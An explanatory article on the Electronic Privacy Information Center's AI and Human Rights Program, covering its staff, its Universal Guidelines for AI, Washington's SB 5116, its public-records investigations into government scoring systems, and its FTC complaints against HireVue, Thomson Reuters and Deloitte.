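# EPIC's AI and Human Rights Program and Its Lawyers, Including Ben Winters and Grant Fergusson

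## The program, its people and its aims

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is a nonprofit research and advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that has worked on privacy since 1994. Its lawyers sue companies and agencies, demand government records, comment on proposed rules and advise legislators. Around 2019 EPIC set up an AI and Human Rights Project, now called a program, to apply those methods to artificial intelligence. The program's early work concerned software that scores or screens people, for instance to help decide who gets bail, a job interview or a welfare payment.

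EPIC takes no money from corporations or government agencies, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. Its income that year was $3.04 million. Grants and contributions supplied $1.57 million, from funders including the Ford Foundation, Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Heising-Simons Foundation. Another $1.37 million came from awards, which reflect a legal doctrine called cy pres. When money from a class action settlement cannot practicably reach the people harmed, a court can direct it to a group whose work serves them. One such award came from the litigation over Google's Street View cars. Companies' money therefore reaches EPIC only with a court's approval. Income from awards is also uneven, at $1.49 million in 2022 and $0.59 million in 2023.

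### From algorithmic transparency to the Universal Guidelines

EPIC took an interest in algorithms before it created the program. Marc Rotenberg, then EPIC's president, called for "algorithmic transparency" at an OECD forum in Japan in 2014, according to the news log on EPIC's *AI and Human Rights* page. EPIC launched a public campaign under that name in 2015. The original demand was fairly narrow. EPIC wanted anyone judged by an algorithm to be able to find out how it works.

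By 2018 the demand had grown into The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a list of twelve rights, duties and prohibitions. The Public Voice, a civil society coalition that EPIC organizes, presented the list in Brussels on 23 October 2018, during the international conference of data protection commissioners. A draft from the month before, still on EPIC's website, places primary responsibility for an AI system on the institutions that develop and deploy it. The final text adds those that fund it.

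Four of the twelve items cover much of what the program later asked of governments. The first is a person's right to know the basis of an AI decision about them, including the factors and logic behind it. A companion note, The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018), acknowledges that an individual may not be able to interpret a particular decision, but still calls for an explanation to be possible so that someone independent can check it.

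The right to a human determination is weaker than its wording suggests. The guidelines state that "All individuals have the right to a final determination made by a person," but the drafters admit in the memorandum that no person could step in before each automated decision in a self-driving car. They say instead that a person must assess the outcome when an automated system fails. That amounts to a right of review after the event, and the guidelines set no standard for the reviewer, who could approve whatever the software produced.

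The ban on secret profiling is a single sentence stating that no institution may "establish or maintain a secret profiling system". It derives from another item, the duty to make known which institution is responsible for a system. The aim is to stop organizations from knowing a great deal about people who do not know the organizations exist. The ban does not define "secret", so it is unclear whether it covers a fraud-detection model that is publicly known but uses confidential factors.

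Under the duty of assessment, an institution should deploy an AI system only after it has adequately evaluated the system's purpose, benefits and risks. The memorandum is stricter than the guideline. It states that a central purpose of the evaluation is to decide whether the system should exist at all, and that the project should stop if the evaluation reveals substantial risks.

The guidelines are not binding. EPIC has used them as a standard for criticizing particular systems and as a draft for legislators. Rotenberg (2018), in *AI RFI Response*, presented them to the US National Science Foundation three days after the Brussels launch. By July 2021 EPIC was proposing them as the basis for federal legislation and said that more than 250 experts and 60 organizations in 40 countries had endorsed them. These endorsements show agreement among specialists and advocates, but Congress has not enacted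 the guidelines.

### Terms and legal tools

An automated decision-making system is software that makes decisions about people, or helps officials or companies make them. It can range from a simple points table to a complex machine-learning model. A pretrial risk assessment tool, for example, uses facts about a defendant, such as age and criminal record, to score the chance that the person will miss court or face a new arrest if released before trial. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces text, images, audio or video on request. It raises different legal problems because its output usually isn't a judgment about a particular person.

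The program relies on public records requests to find out which systems governments use. These are requests for documents under the federal Freedom of Information Act or a state equivalent. Agencies may withhold some material, such as trade secrets, and a requester can challenge a refusal in court. Requesters can get documents about a private company this way only if a government body holds them.

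An impact assessment is a documented review of an AI system's purpose, benefits and risks by the organization that builds or uses it. Its weakness is that the reviewer is often the party that wants the system. Data minimization is the rule that an organization may collect and use only the personal data it needs for the service a person has requested. This limits what a company can later feed into an AI model.

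Complaints about companies go mainly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC can demand documents, sue, and bind a company to a settlement order that lasts for years. In some cases it has made companies delete algorithms built on improperly obtained data.

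The FTC's powers are limited, though. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, only for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the agency's most-used method of recovering consumers' money. The FTC does not ordinarily police a state welfare office, although it can pursue the contractor that built the office's software. Anyone may file a complaint, but the FTC need not act on it, and consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves.

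EPIC tried to fill part of the gap in February 2020, when it petitioned the FTC for a rule on the use of AI in commerce. In April 2021, the FTC warned companies in a blog post that selling or using racially biased algorithms could break the law. EPIC reported this under the headline "Racially Biased AI Violates FTC Act", which slightly overstates the warning, because a blog post indicates what the agency may pursue but does not bind courts.

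### Winters, Fergusson and Schroeder

Ben Winters came to EPIC as a 2019 fellow of Equal Justice Works, a nonprofit that places early-career lawyers with public-interest organizations. The Philip M. Stern Fellowship paid for his post, and he worked on technology in criminal justice. In *Technology Adoption around the Criminal Justice System is a Tightrope*, Winters acknowledged that some places had adopted pretrial risk assessment tools to hold fewer people in jail. But he argued that a tool that learns from racially biased crime records will give biased scores, so someone could be denied bail because of their zip code or income. This is a good reason to distrust a score, but it does not settle whether judges do better without one, which is the comparison that defenders of the tools care about.

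Winters was still a fellow in January 2021. Later that year, EPIC's staff page listed him as counsel and leader of the AI and Human Rights Project, and by September 2023 he was senior counsel. He spoke for EPIC at an FTC event on 25 January 2024. Winters (2025) writes in *CFA State AI & Privacy Update # 1* that he then had a "short stint" at the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, where his work arose partly from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. He joined the Consumer Federation of America (CFA), an association of more than 250 consumer groups, in October 2024. He therefore left EPIC between late January and the autumn of 2024. According to CFA's *Ben Winters* page, he was an attorney advisor in the division's policy section and is now CFA's Director of AI and Privacy.

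Grant Fergusson also came to EPIC through Equal Justice Works. As a fellow, he wrote *Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson, 2023), a report on the companies behind state governments' automated systems, to which Winters contributed. In a summary the following month, Fergusson described his field as AI and automated decision-making within state and local government. EPIC listed him as counsel in its 2024 report, and he appeared on a panel for the organization on 17 September 2024. By June 2026 he was no longer on EPIC's staff page, so he left between those dates.

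Calli Schroeder now directs the program. She joined EPIC in 2021 as global privacy counsel, after an internship with an FTC commissioner and several years of privacy compliance work for private clients, and was director by the time of the 2024 annual report. She still leads EPIC's international privacy work, according to her staff biography, EPIC's *Calli Schroeder*.

EPIC's staff, who numbered 19 on its June 2026 staff page, commonly work across programs. The AI and Human Rights Program is best thought of as a handful of lawyers, most of whom have other duties. EPIC's *AI & Human Rights* page currently lists Schroeder, Caitriona Fitzgerald and Kara Williams as contacts. Fitzgerald is also deputy director and runs policy for the whole organization. Williams, a counsel, testifies before state legislatures on both privacy and AI, according to EPIC's *Kara Williams* page. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji,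 a law fellow and former software engineer, works mainly on AI and human rights but also co-leads work on worker privacy, according to EPIC's *Mayu Tobin-Miyaji* page. Kabbas Azhar, the current Equal Justice Works fellow, divides his time between this program and surveillance oversight, according to EPIC's *Kabbas Azhar* page.

### All AI, or only the risky uses

In September 2020 the European Commission was considering options ranging from no new law, to rules for "high-risk" AI only, to rules for every form of AI. EPIC asked for rules covering every form because, it told the Commission, information collected for a purpose nobody regards as high-risk "can easily be used in a 'high-risk' purpose" later. For example, a music service might collect listening history, which looks harmless, and a lender might later use it to judge credit.

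One argument for a risk-based law is that much AI consists of things like spam filters and spelling correction. Testing and documenting all of it would burden small developers in particular, and regulators with few staff would spend their time on trivial systems. Such a law can also address EPIC's example by imposing high-risk duties on anyone who reuses a harmless system for a high-risk purpose. The EU included such a rule in its AI Act, and its data protection law already restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes. EPIC's argument is stronger in the United States, which has no general federal law of that kind.

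There was also some tension with EPIC's own guidelines, which it recommended to governments in the same period. The drafters had written in 2018 that "not all systems fall within the scope" and that their concern was with systems affecting people's rights, which is already a rough test of risk.

The European Commission took a risk-based approach in its April 2021 proposal, which included bans on general social scoring and on live remote biometric identification by police, plus testing and transparency duties for high-risk uses. EPIC, which had joined European Digital Rights and dozens of other groups that January in calling for outright bans, objected that the prohibitions were very limited and the exceptions vast. The Act passed by the European Parliament in March 2024 kept the risk tiers. It prohibited some systems, required safeguards for high-risk ones and, by EPIC's account, left the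 rest mainly to voluntary codes. It also added duties for makers of general-purpose AI models regardless of how the models are used, which partly met what EPIC wanted.

### Washington's Senate Bill 5116

In the United States, the program had a chance to get much of the guidelines into law at once. Legislators in many states were proposing bills on automated decisions in 2021. Vermont's bill would have required an inventory of government systems, and California's an impact assessment before purchase. Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Systems* compared the bills and noted that Washington State's SB 5116 went further, with outright prohibitions. Winters testified for SB 5116 on 20 January 2021.

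The bill covered any software designed to "automate, aid, or replace" a decision affecting a resident's welfare or rights, according to the Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report SB 5116* (2021). An agency would have had to write an "algorithmic accountability report", in effect an impact assessment. The state's chief information officer would have published the report, taken public comment for at least 30 days, and then approved or refused the system. People would have received plain-language notice and an appeal to a human within 20 days. Vendors would have had to open their systems and data to independent testing. The bill would also have banned discriminatory systems, some profiling, and software that makes the final decision on someone's legal rights.

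In a written statement that Winters signed with Fitzgerald, EPIC (2021) called the bill "exactly the kind of legislation that should be enacted nationwide". It argued that disclosure had to come first. Agencies already used such systems, but neither lawmakers nor residents knew which ones, and nobody could tell whether a system discriminated without knowing what it was and which factors it used. EPIC's leading example was pretrial risk assessment, where two people accused of the same crime could get different bail because of their age, family background or employment. It noted that the Pretrial Justice Institute, once a leading promoter of the tools, had withdrawn its support in February 2020. EPIC also wanted the bill strengthened with penalties beyond court injunctions and help from statisticians in writing the reports.

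Two claims in the statement go too far. EPIC wrote that open government laws don't cover pretrial algorithms because they are proprietary, yet a page earlier it had described winning the release of Justice Department documents about risk assessment tools. It also presented the bill as barring any automated system that would affect legal rights, but that ban, which EPIC singled out as the bill's red line, covered only systems that make the final decision. It probably would not have covered a score that a judge reads before setting bail, because the score is only advice, though the bill's separate ban on profiling might have.

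Nobody testified flatly against the bill that day, but the state's sheriffs and police chiefs and the Internet Association, a trade group, asked what it covered. The examples raised included crime-lab DNA analysis, red-light cameras and screening employees by years of service. A year later the Association of Washington Cities (2022) opposed the bill outright, citing staff time, unfunded reports and new liability. A broad definition leads to such objections, which are close to those made against regulating all AI in Europe. The Senate's budget committee scheduled a session on the bill for 7 February 2022 but took no action, and the bill was dead by 10 March, according to BillTrack50's *WA SB5116*. The committee gave no reason, though budget committees tend to weigh unfunded costs heavily.

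EPIC had told the senators that state commissions on AI were often "plagued with inefficiency" and lacked legal authority. But in 2021 the Washington legislature ordered a study group on how to review and audit automated systems, which reported on 1 December, according to a later *Senate Bill Report* from the Washington State Senate. A member recalled on thenexus.today that the group did agree on principles and recommendations, and Winters joined some of its members at a public meeting on the subject in March 2022. On the governor's instruction, the state's technology agency, WaTech, then issued its *ADS Procurement Guidance* (2023), which can influence what agencies buy but cannot give residents the right to sue that the bill contained.

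## Investigations built on public records

EPIC's lawyers had spent several years demanding records about automated systems before EPIC told Washington's senators in 2021 that disclosure had to come first. Initially, they mainly sought records about the tools that score criminal defendants.

### Risk scores in court

In 2017 EPIC sued the Justice Department for records about risk assessment tools, particularly a report on predictive analytics that the department had sent to the White House in 2014. In August 2018 a federal court let the department withhold the report, according to an EPIC notice that the privacy blogger Dissent (2018) reposted in *Court Blocks EPIC's Efforts to Obtain "Predictive Analytics Report"*. The court relied on a privilege that protects presidents' confidential communications. EPIC objected that neither the Supreme Court nor the federal appeals court in Washington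 had ever let an agency invoke that privilege.

Requests to states and to the District of Columbia went better. EPIC obtained Wisconsin's contract for COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and in 2020 it published *Liberty at Risk*, a report on pretrial tools across the country. The District's Pretrial Services Agency released a validation study and a report on predictive bias, both from 2019, which EPIC posted on its page for *Screened & Scored in D.C.* The agency's tool calculates a risk score from 43 factors, which cover criminal history, the current charge, any existing involvement with the justice system, drug tests, and social and demographic facts. The agency uses the score to recommend release conditions. A validation study compares scores with what defendants later did, so unlike a contract, it can show how often a tool is wrong.

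Fergusson recounts the case of Eric Loomis, who lacked such information when he challenged a Wisconsin court's use of COMPAS in sentencing him. The state's supreme court ruled against Loomis because the sentencing judge had also weighed other factors. Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, opposed the request partly because "it is unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender".

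### EPIC v. AI Commission

EPIC's biggest court victory on AI records concerned the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop AI for security and defense. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's cloud business. In its first year, the commission received more than 100 briefings and held dozens of meetings, all closed to the public, according to EPIC's history of the case. EPIC asked for the commission's records and access to its meetings, and sued in September 2019.

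The case depended on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act covers only documents that already exist, while the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires certain advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their records while their work is under way.

The government first argued that the commission was not an "agency" under the Freedom of Information Act. Judge Trevor McFadden disagreed in December 2019, because Congress had made the commission an "establishment in the executive branch", which the act lists as a kind of agency. EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019) quotes him comparing the government's plea not to read the act literally to "a stranger offering candy to a child". The government then argued that a body subject to that act could not also be subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

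In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Judge McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that argument too and ordered the commission to open its meetings and records. EPIC lost only its claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which defines an agency more narrowly. Under that act, an agency must have substantial independent authority, such as the power to investigate or to make binding decisions.

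EPIC (2020) reported that the commission had scheduled its first public plenary meeting for 20 July 2020. By the end of February 2021, the commission had released 14 batches of records. They included an outside presentation that endorsed AI tools for screening job applicants and an internal report on China that called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI. The records show what the commission's members and staff were reading but don't prove that they agreed with it.

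The commission's final report, in March 2021, recommended impact assessments and an independent auditor for federal AI systems. It proposed none of the binding limits on AI that EPIC had urged. The parties settled that July, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021). EPIC had opened the commission's work to the public, but there is little sign that it changed the recommendations.

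### Screened and Scored in the District of Columbia

In 2021 EPIC's lawyers set out to learn which agencies in their home city used automated decision-making systems. They had a practical problem. A request has to describe the documents well enough for an official to find them, which is hard to do without the name of a product or vendor. EPIC and EFF (2022) argued in a court brief that they needed to know contractors' identities to write properly scoped requests. (EFF is the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.)

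In June 2021, EPIC asked the District's Department of Human Services for its contracts and bids with Pondera Solutions, a fraud-detection vendor (EPIC, 2021). It also asked for records on any other automated system the department used for food assistance, Medicaid and several other programs. Within a month, EPIC had Pondera's proposal and contract, and learned from them that the software could treat long trips to shops as a sign of fraud (EPIC, 2021).

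EPIC spent 14 months combining public records requests with legal research and interviews. *Screened & Scored in the District of Columbia* (EPIC, 2022), published on 1 November 2022, reports 29 automated tools. It also contains four case studies and two vignettes meant to convey what being scored feels like, though the vignettes can't show how common an experience is.

Accounts of the report give two versions of another number, which may both be right because one counts agencies and the other counts requests. The trade publication Route Fifty's *How to reduce citizen harm from automated decision systems* (2022), based on an interview with co-author Thomas McBrien, refers to "about 20" agencies, a fair count given that EPIC's own table names 19 public bodies. Digital Government Hub's *Screened & Scored in the District of Columbia* refers to "over 20 FOIA requests".

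The table has 27 rows, but the total is 29 if one counts two pairs of related tools separately and counts Pondera's software once for each of the two departments that bought it. The entries vary widely and include a fingerprint-matching system, a police gang database, credit-style ratings of companies that bid for city contracts, and a set of charts for planning new schools. The table is a useful inventory of software that feeds into government decisions, but not every tool in it is an algorithm that judges residents.

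The Department of Youth Rehabilitation Services' Structured Decision Making tool helps staff decide where to place young offenders. The department developed it with the Annie E. Casey Foundation, a children's charity. The tool predicts how likely a young person is to reoffend, using inputs such as earlier offenses, school attendance and relationships with peers. Staff consider this prediction when deciding how restrictive the placement will be, including whether it is in a juvenile facility. Two teenagers with the same offense could therefore get different placements because one often misses school.

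EPIC got unusually full records on this tool, including presentations on its procedures, a proposed scoresheet for reassessing risk, a demographic breakdown and a 2020 memorandum from a research office. An outsider can use records like these to work out how a score affects a placement. To judge whether the tool improves placements, a researcher would also need to know what happened to the young people afterward and how staff would have placed them without the tool.

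The District's homelessness council used a questionnaire-based score to help caseworkers decide who gets housing assistance first. If staff presumed someone was highly vulnerable but the person scored too low to qualify for permanent supportive housing, the council used a second, more comprehensive tool. This provided some protection against misleadingly low scores, but it depended on staff noticing them.

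The inventory is incomplete because many agencies refused to share information, citing vendors' trade secrets or other commercial protections. A Yale Law School project that tried to count state algorithms in Connecticut met the same obstacle in 2022. Vendors can argue that fraudsters could exploit a published method. That is a fair reason to withhold the exact signals that trigger a fraud alert, but a much weaker one for withholding a tool's error rate, which helps claimants contest decisions and is of little use to fraudsters.

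McBrien told Route Fifty that agencies should write data minimization into their contracts and track where the data goes next. He also wanted them to audit each system on the people it would serve, ideally through an outside auditor before launch, and to tell people when an algorithm had informed a decision about them. EPIC supported the Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act that year, but the D.C. Council did not pass it before its session ended.

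### Outsourced and Automated

The District's results prompted EPIC to look nationwide. For *Outsourced & Automated* (September 2023), it sent public records requests to state and local agencies in 27 states and the District. Fergusson explains in an appendix that the team used news stories, court filings and public contracting databases to identify agencies with reported AI use. The requests sought contracts, validation studies, data-sharing agreements and internal policies, and most named a system or vendor.

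Of the 47 agencies listed in the appendix, 21 provided no responsive documents. EPIC made up for this with state contracting databases, interviews with agency employees and correspondence with legal aid groups. For example, Michigan's unemployment agency gave EPIC nothing, but Fergusson still analyzed two of the state's unemployment software contracts in detail.

The search produced 621 contracts, which are not a random sample, and Fergusson does not present them as a full picture of the market. Starting from news stories and lawsuits overrepresents controversial systems. States with good contracting databases will appear to buy more AI than states with poor ones. Software that agencies build themselves may leave no contract. Fergusson notes that the Center for Democracy & Technology, another nonprofit, had identified 90 systems in state disability programs in 2020, many of which agencies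 had developed or managed internally.

The 621 contracts do not represent 621 systems in use. Many come from cooperative purchasing, in which one lead state negotiates a master agreement and other states can then buy from it without seeking their own bids. EPIC lists the available products under each participating state, so the entries for Alabama and Alaska, for instance, contain many of the same products at identical prices.

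Fergusson writes in one place that agencies "paid" an estimated $720 million under the contracts, but an endnote explains that the estimate assumes every participating state used every listed service at least once. The web page for EPIC's *Outsourced & Automated* (2023) uses a more accurate phrase, "total possible market reach".

EPIC's estimate could far exceed what states actually spent. It lists products from Aisera, which sells generative AI chatbots, at $2,372,080 in both Alabama and Alaska, and they are available to 40 states. At that price in each state, Aisera would account for about $95 million of the estimate even if no state had bought a chatbot, which may be why it ranks fourth among the vendors. The estimate could also be too low in places, since some entries give only hourly rates and a state may use a service many times, so the $720 million is not a record of spending or a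 true maximum.

### What counts as government AI

Fergusson uses "AI system" for any system that automates a process, or that aids or replaces human decision-making. This includes simple software that follows rules written by people. He says he prefers to define systems by their function because experts disagree about the term. The definition is so broad that the contract table includes products for extracting text from documents and for assigning child welfare cases to staff. A reader who takes "AI" to mean machine learning will overestimate how much of it states have bought.

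One of Fergusson's own cases provides a better argument for the definition. Michigan bought an unemployment system called MiDAS from Fast Enterprises for $47 million. MiDAS flagged applicants for fraud if they left a field blank, and it also miscalculated income. People who disputed an accusation received a questionnaire pre-filled with answers that would get them flagged again. The system falsely accused more than 40,000 residents. Crude rules can produce errors like these, and a law or survey limited to machine learning could miss them.

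Fergusson groups the systems that affect decisions about people into four functions:

- Risk scoring estimates how likely someone is to do something, such as drop out of school or reoffend after an arrest.
- Eligibility screening compares an applicant's information with the criteria for a government service.
- Fraud detection looks for inconsistencies between an application and government or commercial databases.
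- Predictive policing, as he uses the term, covers crime mapping and also automated surveillance of public places.

A single product can combine several of these. Deloitte, the consulting firm and the most prominent vendor in the report, sells an unemployment insurance system called uFACTS that screens for both eligibility and fraud. Fergusson names nine states that use it, including California, New York and Ohio. When someone applies for benefits, uFACTS connects the application with Deloitte's own database, then uses proprietary code and data tables to evaluate whether the person is eligible. He writes that in some cases it may reject a claim without human review.

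Fergusson also writes that Deloitte incorporates applicants' data into its commercial database without their express consent. That would be serious, but the case study cites no contract clause to support it. The one concrete failure he describes is a 2021 security breach in Ohio. An employee of Randstad, a Deloitte subcontractor, opened applications and removed fraud flags for money, and she could still get into the system after Randstad fired her. The breach is good evidence of weak access controls, but it doesn't show how often uFACTS wrongly rejects people, and the case study gives no error rate.

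### Changing how states buy

Deloitte succeeded partly because of how states buy software. Agencies normally publish their requirements and compare bids, but during the pandemic many states used emergency exemptions to skip this step. Fergusson cites a *Forbes* figure that Deloitte made more than $410 million from uFACTS contracts with at least eight states that had not sought competing bids. Haste is a plausible reason for poor vetting, but the states also had to pay a surge of unemployment claims, and normal procurement can take months or years.

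Fergusson first proposes that agencies audit systems before and during use, and ban the most harmful kinds, such as software that claims to read emotions. He also wants states to require certain terms in every AI contract. These terms would restrict what a vendor can do with people's data, require the vendor to report how the system works, let the agency take over or end the system after a set time, and guarantee human review. He says people affected by a decision should get notice and a way to appeal, and an agency that can't afford proper oversight should leave the decision to its staff.

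Without a new statute, an agency can write "third-party beneficiary rights" into a contract, which would let a person harmed by the system enforce the contract directly. This is appealing after the failure of bills like Washington's SB 5116. But the vendor has to agree to the term, and Fergusson himself observes that agencies often lack the expertise to negotiate. A vendor facing thousands of possible claimants would probably charge more or refuse.

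He takes another model from Michigan's contract with Deloitte to replace MiDAS. He gives the contract's price as $78 million in the main text and $59 million in an endnote. Deloitte must deposit its source code with an independent agent, who can compare it with the running software at the state's request. This is better than the MiDAS contract, which let the state audit only finances and data security. The agent would check that the deposited code is complete and accurate, but code that passes could still apply the wrong rule to a claimant's income, so the state would also need to test the software's decisions.

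### From purchase to harm

A contract shows what an agency agreed to buy, on what terms, and sometimes for what purpose. It can also show what the agency failed to ask for, such as an audit. To prove that a system makes mistakes, someone has to compare its outputs with the facts. In Michigan, litigation brought the false fraud accusations to light.

Records requests can produce that kind of evidence if they cover scores and outcomes. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for thousands of people in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was later charged with new crimes. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Fergusson reports this inaccurately, writing that Black defendants received high scores almost twice as often as white defendants, without limiting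 the comparison to those who did not reoffend. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. ProPublica's finding and the company's claim can both be true when the groups' measured reoffending rates differ, so even good outcome data can leave a dispute about what counts as fair.

In July 2024, EPIC (2024) followed up on one of the vendors from its D.C. research by asking the D.C. Housing Authority for validation studies of RentGrow, the authority's tenant-screening service, and for the procedure for applicants to correct their reports. EPIC had obtained the contracts through a 2021 request. In its December 2025 answer to a lawsuit, RentGrow (2025) admitted that it had contracted with the authority. This confirms what EPIC had found about the purchase but does not show whether the screening is accurate.

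Some governments have begun to count their own systems, but these counts can also mislead. A 2023 California law required an inventory of "high-risk" automated systems in state government. The state's technology department asked nearly 200 state bodies and reported in 2025 that none of them used any. Fergusson had listed California among the states that screen unemployment claims with uFACTS. The two findings may not conflict, because the law covers only systems derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, and an agency could decide that rule-based software falls outside it. The department also relied on the agencies' own reports.

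## Complaints and lawsuits against companies

EPIC can use what it learns about a system to ask a regulator to act against the company that sells it. In a complaint to the FTC, which is more like a letter than a lawsuit, EPIC describes the company's conduct, argues that it is unfair or deceptive, and lists the orders it wants the FTC to issue. Neither the company nor the FTC has to reply. The FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so years of silence may mean that it ignored a complaint or that it investigated and dropped the matter.

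EPIC's complaints about AI also cite the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The United States endorsed the principles in 2019, and EPIC argues that they are among the "established public policies" the FTC may consider when it judges whether a practice is unfair. The FTC Act does not let the agency make public policy its primary basis for finding a practice unfair, and EPIC still has to show substantial injury.

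### HireVue and the petition for a rule

HireVue, a Utah company, sold employers video interviews that its software scored. EPIC filed a complaint about the company on 6 November 2019. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company said it collected "tens of thousands of data points" from each interview, including the candidate's intonation and emotions, and used them to predict "employability". Facial expressions accounted for 10% to 30% of the score, and the candidate's language for the rest. Candidates could not see their scores or learn how HireVue had calculated them.

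EPIC based its deception claim on HireVue's own statements. The company said it "does not use facial recognition technology", but it analyzed candidates' faces. The FTC had used that term to include software that only detects a face or reads its expression, and by that definition the denial was false. But a candidate who took facial recognition to mean identifying someone, as many people do, would not have been misled.

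EPIC claimed that HireVue's practices were unfair because secret and possibly biased scores kept people from getting jobs, and applicants could not opt out. It said bias could arise because HireVue modeled its scores on an employer's top performers, who might reflect past discrimination. That is plausible, but EPIC's summary of the case cites no measured error rate. It is also uncertain how widely the assessments were used. EPIC referred to more than 700 employers, while a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database said that more than 100 had used the AI assessments, on over a million candidates. The larger number may include customers who bought only the video service.

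EPIC wanted an injunction and disclosure of the algorithms, according to LexBlog. Bloomberg Law reported that the FTC confirmed it had received the complaint but declined to say more, and that HireVue did not immediately comment. The FTC took no public action on the complaint.

On 12 January 2021 HireVue announced that it would stop using facial analysis. EPIC (2021) reported this under the headline "HireVue, Facing FTC Complaint From EPIC, Halts Use of Facial Recognition", which suggests a connection. HireVue acknowledged the public outcry, but also said that facial data added little now that its language analysis had improved. Most of each score came from language, so HireVue could drop facial analysis and keep most of its scoring. Illinois had also begun to require employers to get candidates' consent for AI video interviews. The complaint probably added to the pressure, but there is no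 evidence that it was decisive.

In February 2020, three months after the complaint, EPIC petitioned the FTC for a rule on commercial AI that would include protections against discrimination and unfair bias. A rule would have covered HireVue's competitors too and let the FTC seek fines for a first violation. In August 2022, the FTC asked for public comment on possible rules for commercial surveillance, including automated decisions, and EPIC sent a long response. The FTC has not adopted the AI rule EPIC asked for.

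### How records became the Fraud Detect complaint

EPIC had much better evidence against Thomson Reuters, the information company that bought the fraud-detection vendor Pondera in March 2020. The first piece was Pondera's proposal to the D.C. Department of Human Services, which EPIC obtained in 2021 while researching *Screened & Scored*. In January 2024, EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) asked the FTC to investigate Pondera's software, now usually called Fraud Detect. Winters and Fergusson signed it with John Davisson, EPIC's director of litigation. EPIC (2024) said the complaint drew on a three-year investigation.

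The complaint cites the proposal, in which Pondera told the department that the software would be a "force multiplier" for an agency with limited resources and would help it find the most valuable cases. According to a 2021 design document, also from the department, the software combines benefit records with data from CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters database of billions of public and commercial records. It raises an alert when something looks unusual, and the number and severity of alerts help determine a household's risk score, which ranges from 0 to 100.

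Two of the alerts could easily make an honest person look suspicious. One flags a trip of 25 miles or more to a big-box store, and the other flags anyone who asks for their card balance 12 or more times in a year. A family that lives far from a supermarket and checks its balance once a month would trigger both.

EPIC also asked the department for accuracy tests and any information on how the contract had affected benefit recipients. The department had neither, so it had no error rate on file and no good way to decide how much weight to give an alert. In its complaint, EPIC treats the lack of records as a sign that Thomson Reuters failed to test the software adequately, but the company could have run tests without sharing them.

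EPIC also cites contracts from Illinois, Indiana, Iowa and Nevada, in which it found no procedure for people to dispute the data about themselves. EPIC is less careful when it asserts in the complaint that Thomson Reuters provides Fraud Detect to agencies in at least 42 states. That number comes from *Outsourced & Automated*, which also counted states that could buy a product but might not have. Tech Policy Press' *January 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2024) then described the system as "used in 42 states".

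EPIC's best evidence of error came from a report by the California legislature's analysts and from newspaper coverage. In December 2020, California hired Pondera to review 10 million unemployment claims. Pondera flagged 1.1 million as suspicious, and the state suspended payment on all of them. More than 600,000 turned out to be legitimate.

The complaint says this gives the software an accuracy rate of 46%, but the figure actually means that at most 46% of the flagged claims were fraudulent. Because most claims were never flagged, the known false alarms were about 6% of all 10 million claims. The share of flags that are wrong matters more to someone whose payments have stopped, so EPIC was right to stress it. But these figures come from one emergency review in one state, and they don't support the complaint's general claim that the software is wrong "more often than not". EPIC also identifies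 the product used in California as ID Risk Analytics, which Thomson Reuters lists separately from Fraud Detect. EPIC says only that it believes the two share the same underlying system.

The complaint offers three legal theories. The first two are that selling poorly tested software is unfair and that Thomson Reuters gives agencies the means to treat people unfairly. The third relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires companies that compile reports on consumers to take reasonable steps to keep them accurate and to investigate disputes. Thomson Reuters marketed Fraud Detect to food assistance and unemployment programs on a web page that also said customers could not use it to establish eligibility for government benefits.

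That contradiction is the complaint's strongest point, because the FTC could pursue it without proving how often the software makes mistakes. The credit reporting law also allows penalties for some knowing violations without an earlier order. Thomson Reuters could answer that an alert is only a lead for investigators. That argument would be harder to make about California, which stopped payments to everyone who was flagged.

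Jon Coss, who ran Pondera before becoming a vice president at Thomson Reuters, had already defended keeping the system's logic secret to thwart fraudsters, but that reason does not justify withholding error rates.

Fergusson told StateScoop that EPIC hoped for an outcome like the Rite Aid case, in which the FTC had just banned the pharmacy chain from using facial recognition to predict shoplifting. In the complaint, EPIC borrows language from that order and asks the FTC to make Thomson Reuters delete improperly built models. The FTC has since taken no public action over Fraud Detect. In a later post about FTC cases against other AI sellers, EPIC said only that it had "encouraged" the agency to investigate a fraud detection system.

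### Deloitte in Texas and the suit against RentGrow

Also in January 2024, EPIC joined two other nonprofits, the National Health Law Program and Upturn, in asking the FTC to investigate Deloitte. Deloitte developed and maintains the Texas Integrated Eligibility Redesign System, which the state uses to decide who qualifies for Medicaid. The groups called the system faulty in their complaint. The FTC has announced no action on that complaint either.

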